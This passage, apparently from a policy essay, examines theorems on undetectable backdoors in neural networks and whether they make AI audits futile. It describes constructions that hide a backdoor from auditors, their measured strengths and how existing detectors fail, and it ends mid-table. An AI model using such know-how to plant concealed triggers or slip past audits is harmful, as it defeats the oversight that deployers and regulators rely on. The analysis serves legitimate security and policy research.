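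The network outputs embeddings, lists of numbers that represent an image, because an ordinary classifier would break the second condition. A classifier with ten classes must reduce its data to ten numbers, and any layer that compresses data this way maps some distant points to the same place. The proof that the backdoor is hard to detect still holds for such a classifier, since it depends only on the frozen first layer. The bi-Lipschitz condition is needed for a separate proof that outsiders cannot do what the key holder does.

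### What the key is worth

A backdoor that nobody can detect gives its owner little if everyone else can manipulate the model just as well. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore define backdoor strength, which for their construction is

strength = (smallest output gap that an efficient outsider can achieve) / (largest output gap for the key holder).

The outsider may choose any two different inputs, while the key holder must produce a partner for whatever input comes along. If the strength is above 1, the key gives its holder a power that no efficient outsider has. The theorem guarantees a strength of at least

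Ω̃(2^(*n*/*m*) / (√(*nm*) · β)),

where β measures how unevenly the later layers stretch distances. With a million inputs and *m* = 1,000, the numerator is 2^1,000, or about 10^301, and √(*nm*) is only about 32,000. β can grow quickly with depth, by a factor of 100 per layer for one common setting, but even then the guarantee has room for more than a hundred layers if their weights are otherwise well behaved. This half of the theorem does need a hardness assumption. Bogdanov and colleagues, who published the work at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, rest it on Learning With Errors, the older problem of which CLWE is the continuous version.

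In a small experiment with 100 inputs, the planted key left a gap of a few ten-billionths, while the best gap that three general-purpose algorithms found was between 0.03 and 0.13. Bogdanov and colleagues put the backdoor's strength at roughly a billion, far more than the theorem guarantees at that size, but the statistical guarantee of concealment no longer holds for a gap so small. They think it plausible that no efficient test would detect the difference but have not proved it.

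Goldwasser and colleagues did not examine how well an outsider could find adversarial examples without the backdoor key. Bogdanov and colleagues report that the earlier paper's Fourier-features backdoor has a strength below one, meaning that an outsider can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. They credit this observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn.

*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, September 2026) supports the same conclusion. It describes an implementation of that backdoor built with standard scientific Python libraries. In the main test, on inputs with 64 entries, adding the real key flipped 87 per cent of the model's predictions, and a better choice of one parameter raised this to more than 99 per cent. Adding a random key flipped 49 per cent. The contrast shows, as Collins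 and colleagues argue, that the backdoor responds to its own key. But the classifier is also very fragile, because adding a random key changes its prediction about half the time. If the random keys were no larger than the real one and attempts are independent, an outsider who tried seven of them would have about a 99 per cent chance of flipping a given prediction at least once.

The undetectability theorem for Fourier features remains true, but it is now a much weaker argument about audits. The theorem rules out an outsider's attack that works on backdoored models but fails on honest ones, because such an attack would distinguish them. The attack must therefore work on honest Fourier-features models too, so an auditor who tested such a model for robustness would have grounds to reject it whether or not anyone had tampered with it. The 2022 result on certifiers is also weakened, because its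 white-box version needs a training method whose honest models have no adversarial examples, and the Fourier-features method does not appear to be one at this size of change.

In a robust classifier, nobody without the signing key can manipulate the output as well as the owner of a signature backdoor can, but the backdoor is not provably hidden from someone who reads the weights. The construction by Bogdanov and colleagues is the one that combines proven strength with concealment from such a reader, for networks that keep a random first layer.

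Collins and colleagues also ran statistical tests on the weights and outputs of their backdoored models, and none distinguished them from clean ones. This is weak evidence of concealment, because the tests checked only whether the numbers looked Gaussian and whether the outputs had the usual spread. None searched for the thin parallel slices in which the secret lies. The tests also found no difference between pairs of clean models, which shows that they do not raise false alarms but not that they can catch a backdoor. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that the sizes they used, at most 128 input entries with the secret spread over at most 40, are not known to be cryptographically meaningful. They did not test detectors that adapt to the model or whether the backdoor survives further training. Their study does show that planting this backdoor requires no special cryptographic software.

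### Image classifiers in common use

Two papers from May 2026 study image classifiers of standard design, including vision transformers, which apply to images the type of network behind today's language models. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, start from a finished classifier and alter only its last layers, which turn the features of an image into a choice of class. Nobody can write down the distribution of weights that ordinary training produces, so they created an honest distribution for comparison by adding Gaussian noise to some of the finished weights. The backdoored model has the same noise plus a faint extra variation along a secret direction with only a few nonzero entries.

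Distinguishing the noisy model from the backdoored one is the sparse PCA problem, which the 2022 ReLU construction also relies on. If that problem is hard, no efficient test has an advantage that stays above a fixed level as the layers become wider. The advantage need not be negligible, and known algorithms for sparse PCA make it impossible to prove that it is negligible. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, point out that the ReLU construction has the same limitation.

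Eggen and colleagues object to using the noisy model as a standard of comparison because its weights no longer follow a naturally occurring distribution. Choudhary and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They prove that, under certain conditions, the noise leaves nearly all predictions unchanged, and they measured agreement with the original model of between 97.2 and nearly 100 per cent. They argue that a sound detector must pass the noisy model, which has no backdoor, and will therefore also pass the backdoored model, because it cannot tell the two apart.

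This is a good argument about a detector that only checks whether a model contains a backdoor. An auditor can also check whether the stated training method produced the model, which is the question the 2022 definition addresses. Honest developers have little reason to add such noise, so an auditor who could recognise it might reject every model that had it without treating them unfairly. No one knows whether it can be recognised among trained weights, and the theorem does not address this.

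The experiments covered three small architectures and three sets of images. On everyday photographs in ten classes, the trigger worked between 93.5 and 99.6 per cent of the time. On traffic signs in 43 classes, its average success rate was between 61 and 75 per cent, and results varied widely from run to run. Three published detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, though one reached 0.50 in two of the nine combinations. Each figure comes from ten pairs of models. Goldwasser and colleagues had found success against existing detectors to be inadequate evidence in earlier work.

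The accuracy figures fit the theorem less well. When Choudhary and colleagues planted the backdoor in ResNet-18, its accuracy on photographs of house numbers fell from 94.3 to 85.2 per cent on average, while the noisy comparison model stayed at 94.3. Anyone with the test pictures could usually tell those two models apart by counting mistakes. The theorem's guarantee holds as layers grow ever wider, and this model's layers were evidently not wide enough. The vision transformer never lost more than 1.4 percentage points. A buyer who did not know what accuracy to expect might miss even the larger drop.

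Eggen and colleagues offer experimental results rather than a theorem. They altered a ResNet and a vision transformer along a direction that the trained network already used to separate two classes. They built the change into the output layer, so the network's architecture stayed the same. They report high success rates and almost no loss of accuracy on both ordinary photographs and biomedical images. None of the five defences they tried removed the backdoor without ruining the model.

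Eggen and colleagues' claim that nobody can detect the change is a conjecture. An auditor who has no clean copy would have to decide which of two distributions the weights came from without knowing either one. That is certainly hard today, but they do not tie the difficulty to a problem that mathematicians have tried for years to solve. It comes largely from how little anyone knows about trained weights, so better knowledge could remove it.

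### Transformers trained in the ordinary way

None of these theorems shows that a trainer can hide a backdoor in an ordinarily trained transformer from someone who reads its weights, though several come close. The theorem of Kalavasis and colleagues allows any training method, including those used for transformers, but the developer has to obfuscate the trained model. Choudhary and colleagues cover vision transformers, using their noisy model as the standard of comparison, and leave open whether suitable triggers exist for language. The theorem of Bogdanov and colleagues would require the developer to freeze a random first layer and control how the other layers stretch distances.

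Draguns and colleagues (2024) also built a backdoor for language models by compiling cryptographic functions into transformer weights. No efficient adversary can trigger it, even with access to the weights. But Eggen and colleagues note that the construction is not fully white-box undetectable. An auditor might see that something was there without being able to trigger it, much as with the signature backdoor.

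Auditors who can only send queries are in a worse position, because the signature theorem also covers transformers, however their developers trained them. Brundage and colleagues found that this level of access is still typical of third-party evaluations. The futility argument therefore has firm mathematical support when applied to auditors who can only query a model, but it needs an extra step for auditors who can read the weights.

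### Two readings of the gap

The theorems could be early cases of a general fact. Within four years they went from covering one-layer networks to covering deep ones, and Bogdanov and colleagues suspect that their theorem extends to other kinds of random matrix. Most suggestively, they find that even in an honest network, a random compressing layer contains pairs of inputs that no efficient algorithm can find, though such a layer is a natural component of machine learning that nobody designed for cryptography. To have a backdoor, the trainer only has to know one of these pairs. Eggen and colleagues go further, claiming that every trained network has internal directions that can serve as backdoors, so an attacker need only identify one. If that is right, large networks should offer more places to hide a backdoor than small ones, and proofs about them are missing only because they are hard to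 write.

The theorems could also hold only for conveniently chosen model classes. In each, the secret is in a frozen random layer, an obfuscated circuit or added Gaussian noise. The researchers know exactly how that part is distributed in an honest model, because training never changes it or because they added it themselves. An indistinguishability proof needs such a known distribution to connect the model to a hard problem. Ordinary training adjusts every weight in response to the data and may disturb the pattern a backdoor depends on. Kalavasis and colleagues think white-box undetectable backdoors are unlikely to exist for arbitrary training procedures, so they restrict theirs to obfuscated models.

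The second reading fits the existing proofs better, since none of them works without such a part, but it gives an auditor only limited reassurance. Trained weights are hard to describe, which makes it hard to prove either that backdoors can hide in them or that a given test will find them. The experiments on image classifiers also suggest that a competent attacker can get past the detectors available in 2026. For an ordinary large transformer, it is therefore reasonable to worry that no known test reliably finds a backdoor, but the claim that no efficient test can find one is a conjecture. The most useful step toward proving it would be to show that a secret planted in the starting weights survives the training of every layer. This was an open question in 2022, and none of the later theorems settles it.

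## The argument that audits are futile, premise by premise

The theorems contain no advice for lawmakers. To turn them into a case against compulsory audits, somebody has to add premises about what audits are for, who trains the models and how much a test is worth if it can miss something. Set out in full, the futility argument runs as follows:

1. Lawmakers require audits in order to show that a model has no dangerous hidden behaviour.
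2. The auditor has limited computing power and examines a finished model that its trainer supplies.
3. The trainer may be adversarial and able to plant an undetectable backdoor.
4. So no audit can show that a model has no dangerous hidden behaviour.
5. A requirement that cannot show this is futile, or gives false assurance.

If every step holds, lawmakers should not require audits.

This version of the argument is a reconstruction. No prominent opponent of audit mandates appears to have published all of it, and no prominent advocate of pausing AI development or banning untrusted suppliers appears to have built a case on these theorems. Parts of the argument, usually without step 5, appear in cryptography papers, talks, blogs and academic work on the limits of AI safety. It still deserves a careful answer because step 4 seems to follow directly from a proof and step 5 sounds like common sense.

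Cryptography can support only the inference to step 4. Premise 1 is a claim about legal texts, premise 3 is about who has the motive and the opportunity, and step 5 is about the value of imperfect evidence. Premise 2 claims that auditors have limited computing power and that they examine only the finished model. The first claim is true of every real auditor, although theorists also study auditors with unlimited computing power, and *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, an essay about AI systems that might hide their aims, separates the results for the two cases. The second depends on what the rules or the developer allow the auditor to examine.

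### What a pass is worth

Suppose a regulator adopts some test *T* that passes or fails finished models. *T* can do anything an efficient algorithm can do with the access the relevant theorem allows, such as send a million queries, analyse the weights statistically or run a trained detector. Let *p* be the probability that *T* passes a model from the honest method Train, and *q* the probability that it passes a model from Backdoor. Both probabilities average over the randomness in training and in the test.

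The definition of undetectability covers every efficient algorithm, and *T* is one of them. So

|*p* − *q*| ≤ ν(*n*), and therefore *q* ≥ *p* − ν(*n*),

where ν(*n*) is negligible. If the test passes 95 per cent of honest models, it passes at least 95 per cent of backdoored ones, less a negligible amount.

By the same inequality, a regulator who wanted to catch 90 per cent of backdoored models would have to reject about 90 per cent of honest ones, as with certifiers of robustness. Adding more tests doesn't help, because a thousand efficient tests run in sequence are still one efficient test, only longer.

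Goldwasser (2024) described the same limit in *On Trust*, a talk to the OpenAI Forum, saying that an auditing firm can tell the two kinds of model apart no better than "50-50 plus epsilon", where epsilon is a tiny number.

For a buyer, what matters is how far a pass should change their mind. Let π be the probability, before the test, that the model has such a backdoor. By Bayes' rule, the probability after a pass is

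π*q* / (π*q* + (1 − π)*p*),

which is almost exactly π when *q* is almost exactly *p* and the test passes a reasonable share of honest models. If the bank thought there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that Snoogle had planted an undetectable backdoor, it should still think so after the model has passed every test.

The bound is looser for the deep networks that Bogdanov and colleagues studied, because the difference is small but not negligible. With a million inputs and a first layer that outputs 1,000 numbers, the difference is around 0.03, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. A test that passed 95 per cent of honest models might then pass only 92 per cent of backdoored ones. At best, a pass would lower the bank's estimate from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,033, which is hardly worth paying for.

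The derivation assumes that the auditor has neither the backdoor key nor a captured trigger, and has no more access than the theorem allows. The inequality compares backdoored models only with models produced by the stated honest method, so it does not apply to a test that rejects models for coming from some other method.

Under those conditions, the futility argument is right that a regulator would be mistaken to treat a passed test as evidence that a model has no backdoor of this kind. A better test of the same sort would not fix this. An honest developer also can't use the finished model to prove that it didn't insert one.

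### Where the inference goes too far

Step 4 is the claim that *no audit* can show the absence of *dangerous hidden behaviour*. The inequality supports only the narrower claim that no efficient test of a finished model can provide evidence against a backdoor of a kind proven undetectable, in a model trained by a method that a theorem covers. Reaching step 4 from this narrower claim takes three unsupported inferences.

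**From some models to all.** The black-box theorem covers every training method, provided the inputs have room for a signature, but the white-box theorems cover only particular methods. Summaries often omit this difference. Goldwasser and colleagues wrote in 2022 that "under standard cryptographic assumptions, detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible", without mentioning the auditor's access or the type of model. Collins and colleagues report that for "a broad class of settings" a client cannot audit a model that an untrusted party has trained. Goldwasser was more careful in her 2024 talk, where she said that the white-box proof concerned one simple kind of network and that it might be possible to detect backdoors in others. She added that the proofs establish hardness only for large enough numbers.

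The white-box proofs depend on a frozen random layer, an obfuscated circuit or added noise, and an auditor can generally recognise the first two. A regulator could therefore refuse to certify any model that contains them unless the developer supplies further evidence. No existing theorem would then show that auditors with full access to the weights are bound to fail on the remaining models, but this would not prove that auditors can find backdoors in them.

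**From "cannot exclude" to "cannot find anything".** The existence of an undetectable backdoor doesn't make cruder backdoors, ordinary errors or discriminatory decisions any harder to find. Suppose a test passes 95 per cent of honest models but only 10 per cent of models with some cruder backdoor. A pass would then lower the bank's estimate of the chance of that backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,500, though it could still provide no evidence about whether the model has an undetectable one.

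How often a trigger turns up matters a great deal here. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates that if each random test input has probability ε of setting off the hidden behaviour, a tester needs

*m* ≥ ln(1/η) / ε

inputs to meet it at least once with probability 1 − η. For a trigger that one input in 1,000 contains by chance, about 3,000 inputs give a 95 per cent chance of setting it off. An ordinary test budget is enough to catch it, whereas none would reach the toy backdoor with *n* = 128, and premise 1 counts both as hidden behaviour.

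The black-box theorem even gives an auditor some reassurance, because the backdoored model and the original behave the same way on ordinary inputs. If the auditor measures how often a loan classifier refuses applicants from two districts, the result will be the same for the backdoored classifier and the original. The measurement correctly describes how the model treats applicants who don't have a trigger.

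The 2022 theorems prove that the key holder's ability to change individual decisions is undetectable. They do not protect a lender whose model routinely refuses one group of applicants. Popular accounts sometimes suggest otherwise, and a reader might conclude from them that discrimination audits are hopeless. In Mathematical Sciences Institutes' *Finding Vulnerabilities in Machine Learning*, for example, Or Zamir, one of the four researchers behind the theorems, describes the discovery as showing that someone can intentionally design a model "to be biased in a way that is completely undetectable".

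**From model tests to audits.** The definition of undetectability compares one model with another, but an auditor may also have other evidence *E*, such as an engineer's testimony or a log of who replaced the random-number generator. The auditor then has to tell the pair (*h*, *E*) produced by an honest trainer from the pair (*h̃*, *E′*) produced by an adversarial one. Even if *h* and *h̃* are indistinguishable, the pairs may be easy to tell apart, because a trainer who plants a backdoor does things that an honest trainer does not. For example, an auditor who found the backdoor key on a company's server would not need to test the weights.

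Some further evidence doesn't help, since the white-box theorems of 2022 hold even if the auditor sees the training data and the random numbers. But the theorems don't cover everything an adversarial trainer might leave behind, and testing the AI system is only one of Apollo Research's five categories of audit. Step 4 would follow if premise 2 were that the auditor sees only the finished model. The argument would then apply only to one audit design, which lawmakers can change.

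### Who invokes the theorems, and for what conclusion

The strongest language that opponents of audits could quote is "decisive negative results," from the 2022 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues. The full phrase covers only current forms of accountability, and only the delegation of learning, where a client hands training to somebody else. Goldwasser and colleagues add that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted party has to assume the risk of a planted backdoor. They call for research on ways to reduce that risk without detecting the backdoor, including methods for proving that training was honest.

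Goldwasser took this further in *On Trust*. She mentioned advertisements that invited customers to test AI products rather than merely trust them, and replied that nobody can verify a model's robustness after training. The ultimate remedy, she argued, is to force the trainer to prove that it is doing the right thing to a verifier who is present throughout training. Her argument therefore supports more and earlier verification. She also discussed how a regulator might receive such proofs, and warned that lawyers would first have to accept them as evidence. When an audience member asked about open-source models, she said that users could take precautions but, in her opinion, should not trust the models.

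The other researchers Quanta Magazine interviewed in 2023 were more cautious. The article described the results as still mainly of theoretical interest and quoted Zamir as saying that the team did not want people to conclude they should stop using machine learning. He thought it might be possible to clean a model without finding out whether it had a backdoor.

Technology commentators mostly concluded that auditing was harder than people had thought. The writer Cory Doctorow covered the theorems in *Undetectable backdoors for machine learning models*, an April 2022 post on his blog, Pluralistic. He wrote that a buyer could never tell a backdoored model from a regular one and that the researchers had no great ideas for reducing the danger. He admitted that he was unqualified to judge the proofs.

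A month later, Pluralistic's *Attacking machine learning training by re-ordering data* discussed a separate attack, in which a trainer biases a model by choosing the order in which it is trained on perfectly representative data. Doctorow complained that the EU's planned AI rules provided for examining data but not their order, and that a regulator who suspected tampering would probably have to take the prime suspect's word for what the order had been. The obvious response is to require better records. The post also wrongly describes the 2022 backdoors as a subtle poisoning of the training data, because none of the constructions alters the data.

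In later posts on Pluralistic, Doctorow treats the problem as one of cost. In one, he notes that the backdoors depend on a client outsourcing training to an attacker, and that training in-house is expensive. In another, he argues that attacks on data, training and software tools have each raised the cost of producing a model, since a careful maker has more to check.

Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, reproduced the paper's abstract in *Undetectable Backdoors in Machine-Learning Models* (Schneier on Security, 2022) without drawing any policy conclusion. Readers went further in the comments. One argued that the only real countermeasure was to make sure that trainers had no incentive to cheat, and conceded that this would be difficult. Another pointed out that somebody will probably use a backdoor, since it serves a purpose, and that an investigator could look for users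 whose unusual inputs coincide with suspicious gains. He thought a backdoor would stay unknown only as long as nobody used it. That is too strong, since a careful owner might use it rarely, but its use could still leave evidence that a test before release can't collect.

Among writers on the limits of AI safety, Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, comes closest to step 4. His *On monitorability of AI* (2024) lists undetectable backdoors among its reasons why monitoring advanced AI is impossible. Goldwasser and colleagues had described the backdoors as a theoretical roadblock to certifying robustness, and Yampolskiy extends that claim to "monitoring AI models" in general.

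The extension is weak because Yampolskiy uses "monitoring" to mean predicting a system's advanced capabilities before they appear. Someone puts a backdoor into a model on purpose, so its existence does not show that unplanned capabilities are unpredictable. Yampolskiy has separate arguments for that claim. He also describes the white-box guarantee as if it applied to models generally.

In a section on international AI treaties, Yampolskiy calls inspection and audit mechanisms essential for verifying compliance, and recommends regular inspections, both on site and remote. This is consistent with doubting that AI systems can be fully predicted, since an inspector may be able to catch many treaty violations without predicting everything a system will do. But it makes his paper a poor source for the claim that inspection is pointless.

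Researchers who have proved other limits on testing tend to ask for stronger oversight. Srivastava's results include failures that involve neither cryptography nor malice. In one of his examples, a company tests a self-driving car on data with very little snow and sells it to someone who drives only in snow. Suppose snow appears in one test drive in 1,000 and raises the car's failure rate by 50 percentage points. By his bound, any method of estimating this owner's risk from 160 random test drives has a worst-case expected error of at least about 10 percentage points, so the sensible response is to test the car in snow.

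Srivastava also shows that, if a secret trapdoor exists, no efficient black-box evaluator can recognise the unsafe behaviour. He concludes from such limits that worst-case assurance requires additional safeguards, including guarantees about training, methods for interpreting a model's internals, and monitoring after release. His calculation for white-box access is encouraging only if the auditor has a probe, a tool that reads the model's internal values and detects the hidden condition better than chance. The number of samples needed depends on the probe's quality, γ, which runs from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfection. By his formula, estimating the risk to within 5 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence takes about 158,000 samples if γ is 0.5, and about 395 million if γ is 0.01. If the backdoor is undetectable even with white-box access, the auditor has no guarantee of finding a useful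 probe.

*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) studies platforms that manipulate audits. It gives conditions under which no efficient audit can be manipulation-proof, and concludes that a platform with a sufficiently flexible model can always game a black-box audit without losing much accuracy. The paper recommends that regulators get more than black-box access, or explore audits in which the platform must provide certificates of properties such as fairness.

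Auditors also face much simpler obstacles. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) describes a 2020 study of polarisation on Facebook during which the algorithm changed without notice, and other cases in which companies delayed or withheld access to data, or supplied data with errors. A company that can do these things has little need for a backdoor built with lattice cryptography. In response, the paper looks for audits that work even when the provider is deceptive.

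### The same theorem under opposite policies

The bank puts the chance that Snoogle's model has an undetectable backdoor at 1 in 1,000 both before and after the model passes the required test. Three regulators could accept this figure and the proof behind it and still disagree about what to do.

The first regulator abolishes the test. To justify this, the regulator must also argue that the test catches too little else to be worth its cost, and that no affordable change would improve it. The theorems support neither claim. The same reasoning would count against voluntary audits, because the inequality is the same whether the law, an insurer or the bank itself requires the test. Someone who opposes compulsory audits but recommends voluntary ones therefore can't rely on step 4. They need a separate objection to compulsion that doesn't rely on cryptography, perhaps that it costs too much or favours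 large companies.

The second regulator makes the requirement stricter. Since inspecting the finished model cannot provide the missing evidence, Snoogle has to provide it another way, for example by proving how it trained the model. Goldwasser's remedy and Srivastava's safeguards are of this kind. The extra premise is that the danger justifies the expense, which could be large. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that proving honest training would take considerably more work than the training itself. If a regulator demanded such proofs for every large model before developers could afford them, the rule would amount to a moratorium, so an advocate of a pause could also use the theorem.

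The third regulator forbids banks to use models from trainers they have no reason to trust. This fits Goldwasser and colleagues' warning about untrusted parties and Goldwasser's remark about open-source models. Its premise is that trustworthy trainers exist and banks can afford them, or that banks can afford to train models themselves. The regulator would also need a way to decide which trainers deserve trust. Nobody can determine this from the weights, so somebody would have to examine the company's staff, security and records, and the ban would therefore require a different kind of audit.

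## What audit and certification rules ask auditors to establish

As of late 2026, the rules in Illinois, California and the European Union mainly require auditors and assessors to establish whether a developer did what it was supposed to do, which they can check without finding a backdoor. Premise 1 of the futility argument, that lawmakers require audits in order to show that a model has no dangerous hidden behaviour, is therefore mostly wrong about these rules. The theorems matter for the few provisions that come close to requiring auditors to show this.

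### Four kinds of claim

Suppose the bank wants some assurance about Snoogle's loan classifier. It could ask an auditor to support any of these claims:

- **The developer followed a procedure.** Snoogle trained the classifier only on the bank's data, and two employees approved every change to it.
- **Someone measured a capability.** The classifier gets 94 per cent of held-out applications right.
- **A safeguard reduced a risk.** Since a loan officer began reviewing every approval above $10,000, fewer bad loans have gone out.
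- **The model has no hidden behaviour.** No alteration known only to Snoogle will turn a refusal into an approval.

The theorems show only that auditors cannot establish the claim about hidden behaviour by testing the finished model. Evidence about procedure comes instead from Snoogle's records and what its employees remember. A backdoored classifier that scores 94 per cent is still that accurate on ordinary applications. The loan officer can reject an unqualified applicant without knowing that the application contains a trigger.

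A test score describes what a model did, but a capability claim worded as "the model can do no more than this" also covers what it would never do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives "this model cannot meaningfully assist with biological weapons development" as an example of a safety claim that outside reviewers might examine. A model could fail every question about weapons in a test and still answer them when a trigger is present. The Forum warns reviewers against this kind of inference from test results, in which absence of evidence is treated as evidence of absence.

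### Illinois: an annual audit of compliance

Illinois is the best place to test premise 1 because it was the first US state to require independent audits of large AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026. California and New York had already imposed transparency and reporting duties, and Illinois went further by adding an annual audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, but the audit duty starts only in January 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

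The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies this duty to companies that train general-purpose models using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. It covers catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind the law lists, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model's escape from its developer's control. Snoogle's loan classifier would fall far outside the law's scope.

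A covered company must publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" that describes its approach to ten matters, including setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities, responding when a model might cross one, and protecting the weights. Each year, the company must also pay an outside auditor for an "independent audit of compliance" with these and the other duties in the same section of the law.

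The auditor's report has to describe:

- whether the company substantially complied
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and how the company could improve
- the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority
- the audit's methods, the information reviewed and any conflicts of interest.

The lead auditor then signs the report to certify the audit's results. This list does not include a finding that the model is safe or that it contains no backdoor.

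The rules on access fit this purpose. The Illinois General Assembly gave auditors a right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the company publishes. The company may require auditors to read these on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The access provision doesn't mention model weights. An auditor could argue that checking a particular promise requires them, but could also complete much of the work with outside-the-box access alone.

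Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from disclosure to verification, in which an outsider checks compliance that companies would otherwise report themselves. This is closer to the statute than two other descriptions. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) says the law requires "third-party audits of AI models", and the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* mentions "independent inspections of AI systems". Somebody who had read only the headlines could easily believe premise 1.

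An opponent of audits could fairly reply that lawmakers care about preventing catastrophes, and that following a procedure is worthless if the procedure doesn't work. But that is a separate objection about whether the companies' frameworks are effective, which cryptography can't settle for most of the ten matters they cover.

Two parts of the Illinois law can nevertheless lead an auditor to claim that a model has no backdoor. One is the duty to comply with a framework that the company writes for itself. If the company promises in the framework to run certain backdoor tests before release, the auditor can confirm that it ran them. A careful company will make that promise rather than promise that no released model will contain a backdoor, which would require the auditor to judge something that tests may be unable to establish.

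The other is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It is in the same section as the audit duty, so the audit appears to cover it. A company that planted a dangerous backdoor and then said its models had none would break the law, but an auditor who examined only the model might never find out. The ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so a company that was honestly mistaken has a defence. To show that a company lied, the auditor would therefore need evidence of what its employees knew.

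### One duty worked through

The practices that an Illinois framework must describe include those that "secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". The company must also implement and comply with them.

Suppose a company's framework promises that two engineers will approve every change to the stored weights. It also promises a log with a fingerprint of each version, a short string computed from the file that will change if anyone alters the file. An auditor could then do the following:

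1. Read the framework and confirm that it covers changes by employees as well as outsiders.
2. Pick 40 changes from the log and look for two approvals of each. If three changes have only one approval, the report has to describe the deviation if it is material.
3. Ask an engineer to try to change a test copy without a colleague's approval.
4. Recompute the fingerprint of the current weights and compare it with that of the last approved version.

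Suppose an employee secretly replaced the model's last layers with backdoored ones after training, and no efficient test of the weights could reveal the change. The fingerprint would still fail to match. This doesn't contradict any theorem, because undetectability is defined for an auditor who must decide whether a model came from honest training or from Backdoor without a record of the honest model. Here the auditor has that record and only needs to check whether two files are the same.

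The theorems don't affect the evidence for this duty, but the duty has two gaps. In the Fourier-features construction, the trainer tampers with the random numbers before there are finished weights to protect. Every later fingerprint would match, so the company could pass this part of the audit with a backdoored model. And if the company's own executives had ordered the backdoor, it is doubtful whether the modification was "unauthorized." A legislature could close both gaps by extending the duty to the training process and to changes that managers approve.

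### California: voluntary audits and registered auditors

California has no equivalent of the Illinois audit duty. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish and follow a framework. Two bills about auditors also became law in September 2026.

SB 813 creates a status for auditors called "independent verification organization", and a state agency has until January 2028 to develop the criteria for granting it. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) defines a covered audit as one that assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems" a company needs to comply with state law. Companies can develop or deploy a model without commissioning such an audit. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that met a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case. The agency must also state publicly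 that its criteria aren't an endorsement of any model.

An earlier version of the bill came closer to premise 1. According to the California State Assembly, it would have counted any assessment of an AI system or model under an "advanced safety standard" as a covered audit. The final text leaves this out and limits covered audits to a company's controls. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office still described the law, in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, as a framework for third-party assessments of the safety risks that AI systems pose. That description has some basis, because the agency has to consider whether applicants can assess such risks. But the office had also called the bill a "voluntary flexible framework", so it is a weak example of a mandate of any kind.

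The companion law, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), regulates the auditors. The state must open a public registry by January 2029, and from then on nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. Auditors may not negotiate for a job with the company they are auditing or have interests that would compromise their independence. They must give the company a report with a signed and dated statement that they conducted the audit according to the law, but this statement does not certify anything about the model.

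The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary as well, and creates no legal duty to prove anything about a model.

### The European Union: poisoning by name

The EU AI Act (2024) comes closer to addressing backdoors than the American laws do. Article 15(5) covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, providers will need, where appropriate, technical measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning (manipulation of the training data) and model poisoning (manipulation of pre-trained components).

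Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient against unauthorised third parties who try to alter their outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities. It also requires the protective measures to be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. On the more natural reading, a provider has to show that it took sensible precautions against poisoning, but doesn't have to prove that every attack failed. An undetectable backdoor defeats one of those precautions, detection by testing the model, but may leave the preventive ones intact. On a stricter reading, under which no exploitable weakness may exist, a provider couldn't prove compliance by testing a model that one of the undetectability theorems covers.

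Before selling or using a high-risk system, the provider has to complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Providers of credit-scoring systems carry out this assessment themselves, so the bank's classifier needs no independent audit under this procedure. The futility argument therefore applies here only to the provider's own claim that the classifier meets the requirements.

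In the EU, some biometric systems need an outside assessor, called a notified body, which examines the provider's quality management and technical documentation. It gets access to the trained model and its parameters only if it makes a reasoned request after all other reasonable means of checking have proved insufficient.

Article 55 covers the most powerful general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk". Providers must evaluate these models, including by adversarial testing, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure. Companies can sign a Code of Practice to help show that they comply. The commitments in its safety and security chapter include protecting model weights from insiders and other threats.

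Before the Code was final, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argued in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* that outside evaluators need access to a model's internals, partly to find hidden backdoors. They say an evaluator could discover stealthy tampering without seeing the training code by examining gradients, which measure how sensitive the outputs are to small changes in the inputs or weights. This may well work for crude backdoors, but it can't work for the networks that the white-box theorems cover. Tlaie and Farrell also want the same access for several other purposes, including tests for bias, robustness and dangerous capabilities, so most of their case would hold even if backdoor detection failed completely.

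The duties then sort as follows.

| Duty | Claim it needs | Do the theorems touch the evidence? |
|---|---|---|
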